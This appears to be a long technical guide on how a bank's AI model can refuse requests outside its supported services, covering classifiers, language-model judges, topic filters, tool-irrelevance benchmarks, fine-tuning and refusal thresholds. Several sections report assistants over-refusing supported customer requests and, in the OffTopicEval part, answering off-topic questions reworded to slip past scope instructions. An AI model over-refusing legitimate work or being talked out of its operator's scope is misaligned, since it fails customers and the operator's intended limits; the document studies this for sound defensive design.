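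final confidence = (1 − f(d)) × confidence

f(d) = d, if d is at least 0.5

f(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(d − 0.5))), if d is below 0.5

With a confidence of 0.9 and a distance of 0.8, the final confidence is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. This is below the platform's default threshold of 0.2, so the assistant refuses.

The second line of the formula keeps the discount small for requests close to a stored example. With the adjustable constant a set to 10, a distance of 0.2 lowers a confidence of 0.9 only to 0.86, whereas multiplying by 1 − d would lower it to 0.72. The discount is the same for every intent, so it doesn't change their order, only whether the top one passes the threshold.

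Without a negative nearby, distance does little to stop mistakes such as treating the request to cancel a transfer as a request to make one. Suppose the classifier labels the request a transfer with confidence 0.98, and the nearest stored example is a transfer request at a distance of 0.2. With the same value of a, the final confidence is 0.93, and the assistant starts a transfer. If the bank has also stored "stop the payment I made to my sister" as a negative, at a distance of 0.15, an added constant of 0.7 raises d to 0.85. The final confidence falls to 0.15, and the assistant refuses.

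### Seen and unseen negatives

Qian and colleagues compared discounting with an extra class on 13 test collections built from eight public datasets. The out-of-domain figures are averages over the eight collections that contain out-of-domain requests.

| Design | In-domain: accuracy on supported | In-domain: recall | Out-of-domain: accuracy on supported | Out-of-domain: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
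| Extra class | 90.4% | 92.8% | 89.4% | 32.7% |
| Discounting | 88.0% | 80.8% | 85.7% | 71.4% |

The in-domain test requests came from the same held-out intents as the training negatives, so the extra class could learn them like any other class. In the BANKING77 collection, for example, the 2,089 training negatives and the 760 unsupported test requests covered the same 19 services. Each service had about 110 training examples, roughly as many as a supported intent has in CLINC150. The extra class's recall was 92.8%, close to its 90.4% accuracy on supported requests. This overlap may explain why an extra class appears better than discounting for unsupported banking requests but worse for football questions.

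Only one of the 13 collections had any out-of-domain negatives for training, and it had just 100, so the out-of-domain requests were new to both designs in nearly every collection. The drop from 92.8% to 32.7% therefore reflects the difference between seen and unseen kinds of request at least as much as that between near and far ones. An extra class might do just as badly on requests for a banking service missing from its negatives.

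Discounting also had the in-domain negatives in its index, but it refused 12 percentage points fewer of those requests. When the bank already knows which unsupported services customers ask for and has many examples, an extra class seems to make better use of those examples. Discounting does better on requests that nobody has collected, but loses some accuracy on supported ones.

Qian and colleagues also used the same distance score in a separate in-or-out classifier. It refused 74.2% of unsupported requests across both kinds, while discounting refused 79.3%. Accuracy on supported requests was 86.9% for the separate classifier and 86.4% for discounting. Their AUROCs were closer than their refusal rates, at 91.7% and 92.6%, so some of the difference in refusal rates may come from where the thresholds fell.

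All the designs did worse on the three smallest collections, which are meant to represent uneven, real-world data and each have 229 to 415 supported training examples. On these collections, discounting refused 54.9% of unsupported requests and was 69.4% accurate on supported ones, compared with 41.2% and 74.7% for the extra class. A bank starting with a few hundred examples should expect results closer to these than to the averages in the table.

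The bank can test how its classifier handles unanticipated services by leaving whole services out of the negatives. For example, it might train on requests to cancel transfers and apply for mortgages as negatives, then test on new requests for those two services and on requests to dispute a charge, which the classifier has never seen. It should repeat this with a different service left out each time and report recall on seen and unseen services separately. The test on unseen services is needed even if recall on seen ones is high, because Zhan and colleagues' extra class made many errors on BANKING77, where their test had only unseen services.

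## Using a language model to judge whether a request is supported

An extra class for unsupported requests can miss requests for any service that nobody thought to include in its training examples. The bank can instead describe its own services to a large language model and ask whether a new request matches one of them. The description then largely replaces the training examples that a classifier would need.

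With a large language model, whether a request is out of distribution is a much weaker clue to whether the bank supports it. A detector built from the bank's own requests can flag a football question because those requests never mention football. The language model has trained on much of the web, including match reports, slang and other banks' help pages, so few requests are unfamiliar to it. Those that are may be routine for the bank, such as a question about a savings product launched last week. The bank's scope is still as definite, and the bank can write it into the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the request.

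With a language model, changing the scope only requires editing the prompt. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, split CLINC150's 150 intents into two lists of 75, as if for two apps, and trained RoBERTa on the first app's requests. RoBERTa labeled 96.8% of that app's requests correctly but none of the second app's, because its final layer had no outputs for the new intents. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, received only the names of the relevant app's intents and scored 94.3% on the first app and 93.9% on the second.

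RoBERTa's zero follows from the way the test works, so Haiku's 93.9% is more informative. The test had no unsupported requests, so it doesn't show whether Haiku would refuse a transfer request after the bank had removed transfers from the prompt. The bank can check this by deleting a service from the prompt and sending Haiku old requests for it. With a trained classifier, the bank would have to train another model for each check.

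### Choosing from a list that includes "none"

The simplest design gives the model the full list of intents plus "none" and asks it to choose one. Rodrigues and Vas tested this on all of CLINC150. They gave Haiku the 150 intent names and an out-of-scope option, but no example requests. They trained RoBERTa and a simpler classifier, which uses words and word pairs, on the same 15,000 supported requests and 250 out-of-scope ones. RoBERTa learned the out-of-scope requests as an extra class.

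| System | Accuracy on supported | Out-of-scope recall | Median time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 90.7% | 36.4% | Under 0.1 ms |
| RoBERTa | 96.0% | 58.1% | 2.4 ms |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2% | 85.6% | 981 ms |

Haiku refused 275 more of the 1,000 unsupported requests than RoBERTa did, but it made about 300 more mistakes on the 4,500 supported ones. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 88.5% for Haiku and 89.1% for RoBERTa.

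The reported F1 scores imply that Haiku wrongly refused about 158 supported requests (3.5%) and RoBERTa about 11 (0.2%). Some of Haiku's advantage may therefore come from refusing more readily. RoBERTa would also have caught more unsupported requests if its refusal threshold had been set to allow 3.5% false refusals, but the paper doesn't report such a test. RoBERTa's recall is about what Larson and colleagues got from BERT in 2019 with the same design. The comparison shows that a prompted model is better at refusing than a basic trained classifier, but it doesn't show how a prompted model compares with the best trained detectors.

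In most of its other mistakes, about 330, Haiku assigned a supported request to the wrong supported intent. One possible reason is that it was given only the intents' names, without descriptions. On ATIS, a collection of questions about flights, Haiku's accuracy was 84.1% and RoBERTa's was 95.9%. Rodrigues and Vas attribute part of that gap to labels that combine two intents, such as flight and airfare. Haiku often answered these with a plausible combination that wasn't on the list. Löwe and Silcock's classifier, which had written descriptions of the categories, did slightly better than Haiku on the same out-of-scope queries, with fewer false refusals. It used a different model, so the descriptions may not explain the difference. Still, a bank that has already written scope statements loses little by adding them to the prompt.

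Haiku also took about 400 times as long as RoBERTa, and one request in 20 took more than 1.8 seconds. Rodrigues and Vas put the limit for natural conversation at half a second. A typed chat can probably tolerate a one-second delay, but phone callers would notice it. Haiku cost 25 cents per 1,000 requests, which is small compared with the cost of a single call to a human agent.

For a phone line, a language model may be worth the delay because it tolerates garbled text. In another test, Rodrigues and Vas turned 120 requests into synthetic speech, added noise and transcribed the result with speech-recognition software. At the highest noise level, the transcripts had a word error rate of 29%. Haiku's accuracy fell from 98.3% on clean speech to 92.5%, while the word-based classifier's fell from 92.5% to 80.0%. They didn't run RoBERTa on the noisy transcripts, so the test doesn't show how well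 a pretrained encoder would handle them.

In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) ran a harder test in which the supported and unsupported requests were all about banking. They treated half of BANKING77's intents as supported and the other half as unsupported. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had to choose one of the supported intents or "fallback". Given only the intents' names, it refused 66.0% of the unsupported requests.

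Adding ten example requests per intent made GPT-4o much better at labeling supported requests but lowered its recall on unsupported ones to 54.9%, perhaps because more of them resembled an example. Recall also fell as the list of supported intents grew. On CLINC150, with only intent names provided, it dropped from 87.4% with 37 supported intents to 78.7% with 112.

### Confirming a classifier's guess

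Sali and Toraman instead ask the language model about only one intent. A small classifier, trained only on supported requests, first predicts the most likely intent. The language model is then given that intent and the new request, and answers yes or no to whether they match. If the answer is no, the system refuses. The prompt stays short however many intents the system has, because it describes only one of them.

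At the bank, a customer's request to cancel a transfer would probably lead the classifier to propose the transfer intent. The prompt might then be:

```
Service: make a transfer
Covers: sending money from the customer's account to another
account, including another account of their own.
Does not cover: cancelling or changing a transfer, or checking
whether one has arrived.
Examples: "send 50 dollars to my brother"
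          "move 100 dollars to my savings"
New request: "cancel the transfer I sent to my brother this morning"
```

Does the new request ask for this service? It may share words with
the examples and still ask for something else. Answer yes or no.
```

The lines on what the service covers come from the bank's scope statement. Sali and Toraman's own prompts include the intent's name, instructions and example requests, but no list of exclusions.

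They wrote three versions. A balanced prompt asks whether the request fits the intent, and a skeptical one warns the model to watch for requests that closely resemble the intent without matching it. A contrastive prompt adds examples from the classifier's second and third guesses, marked as requests that don't belong. These are the results on BANKING77, with the classifier's own confidence threshold for comparison:

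| Design | F1 on supported | Recall on unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with a threshold of 0.9 | 92.7 | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o alone, intent names only | 77.2 | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o alone, ten examples per intent | 90.6 | 54.9% |
| Combined, balanced prompt | 93.0 | 62.7% |
| Combined, contrastive prompt | 93.3 | 70.7% |
| Combined, skeptical prompt | 89.7 | 84.0% |

The contrastive prompt refused 28 percentage points more unsupported requests than the threshold did, with no loss on supported ones. The skeptical prompt added another 13 points but wrongly refused more supported requests: roughly 12%, compared with about 6% for the contrastive prompt, judging by the F1 scores for unsupported requests. The F1 score for supported requests fell by less than this increase because it also improves when fewer unsupported requests are assigned to supported intents. Rewording the prompt therefore has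 much the same effect as moving a threshold, except that nobody can predict how large the effect of a new wording will be.

The threshold is a fairly weak baseline because Sali and Toraman fixed it at 0.9 for every dataset, and a higher value would have caught more unsupported requests. The paper reports that it had 42.5% recall and an F1 score of 61.1 on unsupported requests. One of these figures must be slightly wrong, because F1 can't exceed 59.6 at that recall, even if every refusal is correct. An error of that size would hardly change the comparison with the combined designs.

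The combined design depends heavily on the small classifier. If the classifier mistakes a fraud report for a transfer request, the correct answer to the prompt is no, and the assistant refuses a customer it should have helped. In this design, the language model can stop a wrong action but can't supply the right intent. The bank could reduce these false refusals by asking the language model about the classifier's second-choice intent before refusing.

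This weakness matters more when training data are scarce. Sali and Toraman also tested requests from a real banking application with 88 intents and about ten training examples for each. GPT-4o alone, with up to 45 examples per intent, had the highest F1 score on supported requests (90.2, versus 87.7 for the contrastive prompt), but the contrastive prompt had better recall on unsupported requests (89.6% versus 84.5%).

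Narrowing the question helps weaker language models the most. On CLINC150, Gemini 1.5 Flash refused 54.8% of unsupported requests when it chose from the full list of names, and 96.5% when it only had to check a guess. GPT-4o improved from 81.3% to 96.8%. A bank that uses this design can probably use a cheaper model. But the balanced prompt's recall was far lower on BANKING77, where all the unsupported requests were about banking.

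Sali and Toraman suggest saving money by calling the language model only when the classifier's confidence is low. That would be risky for the bank. In the earlier example, the classifier misclassified the request to cancel a transfer with 98% confidence, so the system would skip the check and start a second transfer. The bank could skip the check for balance questions classified with high confidence, where a mistake does little harm, and keep it for every request that moves money.

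### Filtering by topic

A topic filter runs before the assistant and checks only whether a message is about banking. It can be a small classifier or a language model given a one-line description of the permitted subjects. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) mentions such filters as an existing way to limit what a language model answers, and calls them brittle.

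A topic filter would stop the question about football but let through the request to cancel a transfer, because that request is about banking. The bank would still need another check to tell supported banking requests from unsupported ones. The filter also needs some of the earlier conversation, because a customer who has just asked for one account's balance may type "and the other one?", which has no recognizable topic on its own.

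An operator can also leave out the filter and put the permitted subjects in the assistant's own instructions. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well this works. They set up 21 assistants, including one for a bank, each with instructions that listed what it should do, what it should refuse and what to reply when refusing. Each assistant received 50 English questions within its role, along with 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. It also received versions of the exam questions that the researchers had reworded to look in-domain. The table gives the results for the commercial models:

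| Model | Supported questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Reworded off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 refused more than 95% of both the plain and the reworded off-topic questions. GPT-5 did about as well on the plain questions but answered more than a third of the reworded ones. Among the smaller models, GPT-4o mini refused nearly all off-topic questions, but it also refused about 35% of the questions it was supposed to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered most of the plain off-topic questions and refused most of the reworded ones, so a test with only reworded questions would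 have made it look much safer than it was. Results varied enough among the six models, all from 2025 or earlier, that a bank should rerun a test like this whenever it changes models.

These results also don't show how an assistant would handle a request for a banking service it lacks, because the unsupported questions were exam questions, and rewording them didn't change what they asked for. If a user gets a bank's assistant to answer an exam question, the bank wastes some money and may be embarrassed, but this is much less serious than an unwanted transfer.

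Lei and colleagues also added a reminder after each question telling the model to go back to its instructions. GPT-5 then refused 73.4% of the reworded questions and still accepted 98.2% of supported ones. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 93.8% of the reworded questions but accepted only 56.6% of supported ones. A reminder can therefore improve an assistant's refusal rate on unsupported questions but also make it turn away many customers whose questions it should answer.

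Llama 3.3, an open model, refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions when acting as a human-resources assistant. After it had answered one reworded question, it refused 53.0%. Four other open models mostly became less reliable too, though some still refused nearly all the plain questions. A separate filter that judges each message without seeing the assistant's earlier replies would avoid this problem. It could still see the customer's earlier messages, which should be enough to interpret a follow-up such as "and the other one?".

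### When no tool fits

Many assistants have no separate step for choosing an intent. Instead, the language model receives a list of tools, which are functions it can call by filling in fields. A money-transfer tool, for example, might need an amount and a recipient. A request is unsupported if none of the tools can do what the user wants, and the model should then call none of them.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that includes the standard test of whether a language model can recognize an unsupported request. In its irrelevance tests, the model is given only tools that don't fit the request, and it passes if it makes no call. The documentation for EvalScope's *bfcl v4* lists 240 requests in one irrelevance set and 884 in another.

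Recent models still fail many of these tests. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, report an average score of 80.2% for leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 62.5% for open ones. The researchers attribute the unnecessary tool calls to weak reasoning, but their irrelevance test doesn't isolate the cause.

BFCL's irrelevance tests are also relatively easy because the tools on offer often have little to do with the request, as Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) point out. Their benchmark, *When2Call*, uses closer mismatches. They made these by giving a language model a tool's description and asking it for a related question that the tool can't answer. In one example, a tool can look up student records, but the user wants grades.

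When2Call also checks whether a model that doesn't call a tool answers directly, asks for missing information or explains that it can't help. This matters to the bank because a model that falsely replies "I have cancelled your transfer" would pass a test that only checks that it didn't call a tool. "Send some money to my brother" is a supported request that lacks an amount, so the model should ask for the amount instead of refusing.

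GPT-4o scored 83.8% on BFCL's irrelevance tests and 61.3% on When2Call, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 35.6% and 64.3%. The When2Call scores include questions where a tool call is correct, so they don't measure refusals alone. A bank that chose between the two models on the irrelevance score alone would have picked GPT-4o, which did slightly worse on When2Call at choosing the right kind of response.

Among the open models, Llama models called tools too often. Qwen models and xLAM, a family built for calling tools, often correctly avoided calling one, but they rarely said that they couldn't help. Instead, they made up an answer or asked for more information. At the bank, a customer who wanted to cancel a transfer might answer several questions before finding out that the assistant couldn't cancel it.

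Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* that close mismatches are hard partly because the details in a request may fit a tool's fields perfectly even though the tool does the wrong thing. In their example, a user wants a refund, but the only available tool transfers money. "Cancel the 50 dollars I sent to my brother" likewise has an amount and a recipient, which is all a transfer tool needs.

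To test this, the researchers built 5,050 cases in which the tool served a different purpose from the request, but every detail in the request fitted one of the tool's fields. In one case, the user asks whether a game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the tool checks prices for the Nintendo Switch. Five open models called the wrong tool in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases. When the researchers paired requests with tools at random, the models called the wrong tool in at most 0.16% of cases. Adding more matching details and fields raised the error rate to as much as 90.4%.

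Random pairs differ from the close ones in subject as well as in fields, so that comparison alone can't show that the fields cause the errors. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers kept the request and the tool's purpose the same but replaced one of the tool's fields with one that the request didn't fill. Wrong calls fell by 58% for one model and 83% for another. The tool was just as useless to the user as before, so the matching fields must have caused many of the original errors. The researchers also reduced the errors by adjusting the models' internal activity, but a bank that rents a model from another company usually can't do that.

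The models had at most 14 billion parameters and ran without step-by-step reasoning in the main tests, so larger models may be less prone to the mistake. The bank can check its own assistant by listing the services that need the same details as each of its tools, then testing the assistant with requests for them. For transfers, these services include cancelling a payment, requesting money from someone and setting up a standing order. Such requests will be a much harder test than questions about the weather.

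### Training a model to stay in scope

If instructions aren't enough, the bank can train the language model to decline. Ross and colleagues did this with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They first added examples of declining and of asking for information to the ordinary training data. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCL's irrelevance tests rose from 36.3% to 61.0%, but its accuracy when it should have called a tool fell from 62.2% to 57.5%. It had become too cautious, and at the bank this would mean more false refusals.

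Preference training worked better. Each example pairs a good response with a bad one, and the model learns to favor the good one. Half of the pairs contained a correct tool call and a faulty one, so that the model would keep training on calls while it learned to decline. The irrelevance score rose to 78.1%, and tool-call accuracy stayed about the same, at 62.5%. But the smaller model's tool-call accuracy fell from 57.9% to 54.0%, so the method doesn't always avoid the trade-off.

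A model trained to refuse some kinds of task may still accept other kinds it should refuse. In one setting, Yunis and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarizing news and classifying reviews, and to refuse mathematics and programming. It then refused 95% of new mathematics and programming requests, but only 28% of requests of kinds it hadn't been trained to accept or refuse, such as general questions and recipes. Qian and colleagues' extra class had a similar weakness.

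The untrained model, instructed only to stick to the permitted tasks, refused 70% and 42%. Training on a narrow set of negatives therefore seems to have made the model less likely to refuse unfamiliar kinds of request, although results varied a lot between kinds. This training also reduced false refusals from 10% to 1%. Yunis and colleagues found that training on a wider variety of negatives helped considerably. A small classifier using the model's internal activations refused 91% of the unseen kinds, but it also refused 19% of the permitted tasks.

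Instructing some models to refuse questions has almost no effect. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed four older image-and-text models to refuse certain questions. In a biology test, the models refused at most 3% of those questions. After fine-tuning, they refused 25.5% to 90.5%, depending on the model. A bank that has to use a small or old model may therefore need to train it to follow limits that a newer model would follow from the prompt.

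Training also makes the scope harder to change. If the bank trains its model to refuse mortgage applications and later starts to accept them through the assistant, adding mortgages to the prompt may not override that training. It is safer to train the model to decline requests that fit nothing on the list of services in its prompt, using a different list in each example, and to keep the bank's current services in the prompt.

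## Setting the refusal threshold and reporting errors by kind

Whether the bank uses a trained classifier, a distance score or a language model's stated confidence, it must decide how much evidence that a request is out of scope the assistant needs before refusing it. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how often customers make each kind of request.

### From costs to a threshold

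Suppose a wrong acceptance costs the bank 10 and a false refusal costs 1. Giving a supported request the wrong intent also costs 10, since the customer gets a wrong answer either way. If p is the probability that answering would be wrong, answering costs 10p on average. Refusing costs 1 − p on average, because it does harm only when the answer would have been right. Refusing is cheaper when

10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11

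The assistant should therefore refuse any request with more than a 9% chance of a wrong answer. For other costs, the threshold is the cost of a false refusal divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a wrong answer. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this formula.

The best-known version, Chow's rule, goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). It assigns a fixed penalty of c to every refusal, including correct ones, and 1 to every error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule as refusing when the highest class probability is at most 1 − c. If the penalty for a refusal is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the confidence threshold is 0.9, compared with 10/11, or about 0.91, in the bank's calculation. A fixed penalty suits a bank that sends every refused customer to a human agent,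 because the call costs the same whether or not the assistant could have helped.

These two ways of counting are easy to mix up. In Elkan's example, a cost table published with a German dataset of loan applicants assigned a cost of 1 to rejecting a good applicant and 0 to rejecting a bad one. The two costs should be equal, because the lender lends no money in either case and its cash flow is the same. The table counted the lender's missed profit as if it were a payment.

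The bank can also set a separate threshold for each intent. If reading out a balance by mistake costs 2, the assistant should refuse balance requests only when the chance of a wrong answer is above 1/3. If a mistaken transfer costs 100, it should refuse above 1/101, or about 1%. The cost can also depend on the individual request. In Elkan's credit-card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount of the payment. The bank could similarly set a lower threshold for a transfer of 5,000 dollars than for one of 5 dollars. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also recommends a threshold per class, but its reason is that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

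Many assistants use a default threshold instead. Qian and colleagues kept the default of 0.2 on IBM's platform because few designers would tune it. If the platform's confidence were a true probability, that default would make sense only if a false refusal were four times as harmful to the business as a wrong acceptance. But the platform's confidences don't add up to 1, so nobody can work out the implied ratio from the threshold alone.

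### When 98% confidence doesn't mean 98%

The cost formula works only with calibrated probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between the two. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) measured it for 41 models on 500 requests. The gap was 0.066 for one version of Qwen2.5 and 0.768 for SmolLM2, a small model that had the largest gap of the 41. A threshold of 0.91 would therefore be much less reliable for SmolLM2.

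A language model's stated confidence has a similar problem. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents consistently reported confidence higher than their success rate, although it was still useful for ranking. For classifiers that rank well but give extreme probabilities, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by trial on labeled data instead of taking it from the formula.

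Recalibrating on supported requests fixes only part of this. Suppose the bank has recalibrated its classifier so that, among supported requests given 98% confidence, it labels 98% correctly. Now 1,000 live requests arrive with that confidence, and 100 of them are unsupported. The classifier gets 882 of the 900 supported requests right and all 100 unsupported requests wrong, so its accuracy is 88%. That is below the 91% threshold set by the bank's costs, so the classifier should refuse all 1,000 requests, but it answers them because its confidence is 98%. The calibration data could not have revealed this problem because it contained no unsupported requests.

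The probability of a wrong answer has two parts:

p = u + (1 − u)(1 − c)

Here u is the probability that the request is unsupported, and c is the confidence, calibrated on supported requests. To estimate u, the bank needs to know how common unsupported requests are and how much more likely this text is among them than among supported requests. Suppose 5% of requests are unsupported, and wording like that in the request to cancel a transfer is three times as common among them as among supported requests. Then u is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.95), or 14%. With a confidence of 0.98, p is about 15%, so the assistant should refuse.

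*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) proves that the best possible rule always combines these two kinds of evidence, the risk of a wrong label and the likelihood ratio between unsupported and supported inputs. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly confidence can perform without the likelihood ratio, using an example in which all the known classes are equally likely for a given input. With the bank's three intents, the confidence would be 1/3 whether the chance that the request is unsupported is 1% or 99%, so no confidence threshold could separate the two cases.

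In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), one hosted model ranked in-scope requests above out-of-scope ones with an AUROC of 92.1%. But it still accepted 31% of out-of-scope requests at a threshold that kept its error rate on accepted in-scope requests near 5%. With an explicit out-of-scope option and a new threshold chosen by the same rule, it accepted 19.5% of out-of-scope requests and still routed about 92% of in-scope requests.

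### The share of requests that are unsupported

Even a detector with good error rates can be wrong in about half of its refusals. Suppose 5% of 10,000 requests are unsupported, and the detector has an out-of-scope recall of 90% and a false-refusal rate of 5%. It correctly refuses 450 of the 500 unsupported requests and wrongly refuses 475 of the 9,500 supported ones. Its out-of-scope precision is 450 out of 925, or 49%.

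The table shows the same assistant with other shares of unsupported requests. The last row uses the share in Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues' banking test.

| Share unsupported | Correct refusals per 10,000 | False refusals per 10,000 | Out-of-scope precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 73% | 6,570 | 135 | 98% |

A precision of 98% on a benchmark could thus become 49% at the bank with the same detector. F1 scores also depend on the share of out-of-scope requests, because they include precision. Recall and the false-refusal rate don't, so the bank should report those and calculate precision separately for its own traffic.

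The share of unsupported requests also affects which threshold is best. A more lenient setting than the one above might have 80% recall and 1% false refusals. With 5% of requests unsupported, the stricter setting makes 50 wrong acceptances and 475 false refusals. If each wrong acceptance counts as ten false refusals, its weighted total is 975, compared with 1,095 for the lenient setting. With 1% unsupported, the totals are 595 for the stricter setting and 299 for the lenient one. The bank can compare all candidate thresholds this way by counting errors on labeled requests, without calibrated probabilities. It should also count supported requests that get the wrong intent, which this example leaves out.

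If the bank has a probability that a request is unsupported, it can adjust that probability when the share of unsupported requests changes. Elkan gives a formula for this, which is simplest in terms of odds. Suppose half of the labeled requests were unsupported, and a model trained on them gives a new request an 80% chance of being unsupported, or odds of 4 to 1. If 5% of live requests are unsupported, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the new request's odds become 4 to 19, or a probability of 17%. The adjustment assumes that the kinds of unsupported requests stay the same and only their share changes. That assumption fails if the labeled unsupported requests were mostly about football and the live ones are mostly about canceling transfers.

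### Recall for each kind of request

A single recall figure can hide this difference. Suppose a detector refuses 97% of out-of-domain requests and 60% of unsupported banking requests. If 90% of the unsupported test requests are out-of-domain, its pooled recall is

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 60% = 93%

If 80% of the unsupported requests in live traffic are about banking, its recall there is

0.2 × 97% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%

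An operator who expected 7 wrong acceptances per 100 unsupported requests would get 33, most of them in the group where mistakes are hardest to notice.

Test sets can be even more lopsided than this. One of the banking collections in Qian and colleagues' study has 100 in-domain unsupported test requests and 1,350 out-of-domain ones. A detector that accepted all 100 in-domain requests but refused every out-of-domain one would still have a recall of 93%. Their extra-class design was much better at refusing in-domain requests than out-of-domain ones, but a reader could not tell this from its pooled recall of 64.8%.

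A test set with equal numbers of each kind can still give a misleading overall score. Arshinov and colleagues gave each of their four grades of distance the same weight, so where all four were available, a quarter of the out-of-distribution inputs were gibberish. Random strings of letters are unlikely to make up a quarter of the unsupported inputs that customers send. A detector that refused all the far and very far inputs but only half of the close and mid-distance ones would score 75% on such a set. Balanced test sets are useful for comparing kinds of request if the results are reported separately for each kind.

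### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Distance scores with excellent AUROCs can fail almost completely when used to decide which inputs to refuse, as Khosla and Gangadharaiah found in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques* (2022).

They fine-tuned RoBERTa on seven datasets and chose each threshold to maximize the sum of accuracy on supported requests and recall on unsupported ones. In the first setup, also used in earlier research, they chose the threshold using the same supported requests that had helped to tune the classifier. In the second, they set aside a third of those requests and used them only for the threshold. The table shows the F1 score averaged over all classes, including the out-of-scope class, and AUROC in the first setup. AUROC in the second setup differed by less than one point.

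| Test data | Score | AUROC | F1, shared data | F1, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | Highest class probability | 96.5 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| CLINC150 | Cosine similarity | 97.4 | 53.8 | 94.1 |
| CLINC150, banking only | Highest class probability | 93.5 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| CLINC150, banking only | Mahalanobis distance | 96.6 | 20.7 | 84.2 |
| BANKING77, 27 intents held out | Highest class probability | 90.6 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
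| BANKING77, 27 intents held out | Cosine similarity | 93.5 | 7.3 | 80.0 |

With shared data, the scores that ranked requests best led to the worst decisions. On the banking part of CLINC150, Mahalanobis distance had an overall accuracy of 75.4%. An assistant that refused everything would have scored 73%, because 73% of the test requests were unsupported. The F1 score on supported intents was only 14.3, which suggests that the system was refusing nearly all supported requests.

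Khosla and Gangadharaiah attribute the failure to overfitting. The classifier had adapted slightly to the validation requests, so these looked more typical than new supported requests did. On the validation data, Mahalanobis distance separated supported from unsupported requests perfectly, but the resulting threshold was far too strict for the test data. The cause may be even simpler for cosine similarity, because that score compares a request with the closest validation request, and each validation request is identical to itself. The bank can avoid both problems by using different labeled requests for training, tuning, choosing the threshold and testing.

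The repaired results still don't show how well each score handles requests like the one to cancel a transfer, because the study combines in-domain and out-of-domain requests into one class.

AUROC also does not measure how far apart the scores for supported and unsupported requests are. A detector that scores every supported request 0.50 and every unsupported one 0.51 gets a perfect AUROC, although a tiny change in the scores would make any threshold between them fail. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, propose a measure that penalizes such poor separation. AUROC doesn't measure whether accepted requests get the right intent, either. In an example with synthetic data, Franc and colleagues compared a detector with an AUROC of 88% to one with 76%. On OSCR, which also counts correct labels, the first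 scored 82% and the second 86%. But the second detector could not meet a basic requirement of accepting at least 70% of supported inputs and at most 20% of unsupported ones, so neither measure was enough by itself.

### Error rates with opposite meanings

An error rate at 95%, often written FPR95, can measure either kind of mistake. Qian and colleagues count the unsupported inputs that the detector accepts, as does *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on arc welding. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* instead counts the supported inputs that the detector flags.

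The two figures can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose the suspicion scores of supported requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unsupported requests follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. A threshold of 1.64 accepts 95% of supported requests and lets through 25% of unsupported ones. To refuse 95% of unsupported requests, the threshold must drop to −0.29, and the system then refuses 61% of supported ones. One paper would report 25% and another 61%. Neither figure describes the bank's assistant unless the assistant uses the corresponding threshold.

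"Precision" can also refer to either group. Franc and colleagues define it as the share of accepted inputs that are in-distribution. In the earlier example with 5% unsupported requests, the assistant accepts 9,025 supported requests and 50 unsupported ones. Its precision by this definition is 99%, while its out-of-scope precision is 49%. Describing error rates in words, such as "the share of unsupported requests that the assistant accepted", avoids the confusion.

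### Conformal refusal

A bank that has just launched its assistant may have plenty of supported requests and hardly any unsupported ones. It can set its refusal threshold to accept a target share of the supported requests, which is one of two options that Rashwan and colleagues describe for DROID. The other option, maximizing accuracy on the supported requests, wouldn't work because refusing a supported request never makes its label correct, so raising the threshold can't improve that accuracy. Conformal prediction makes the target-share approach precise and adds a guarantee.

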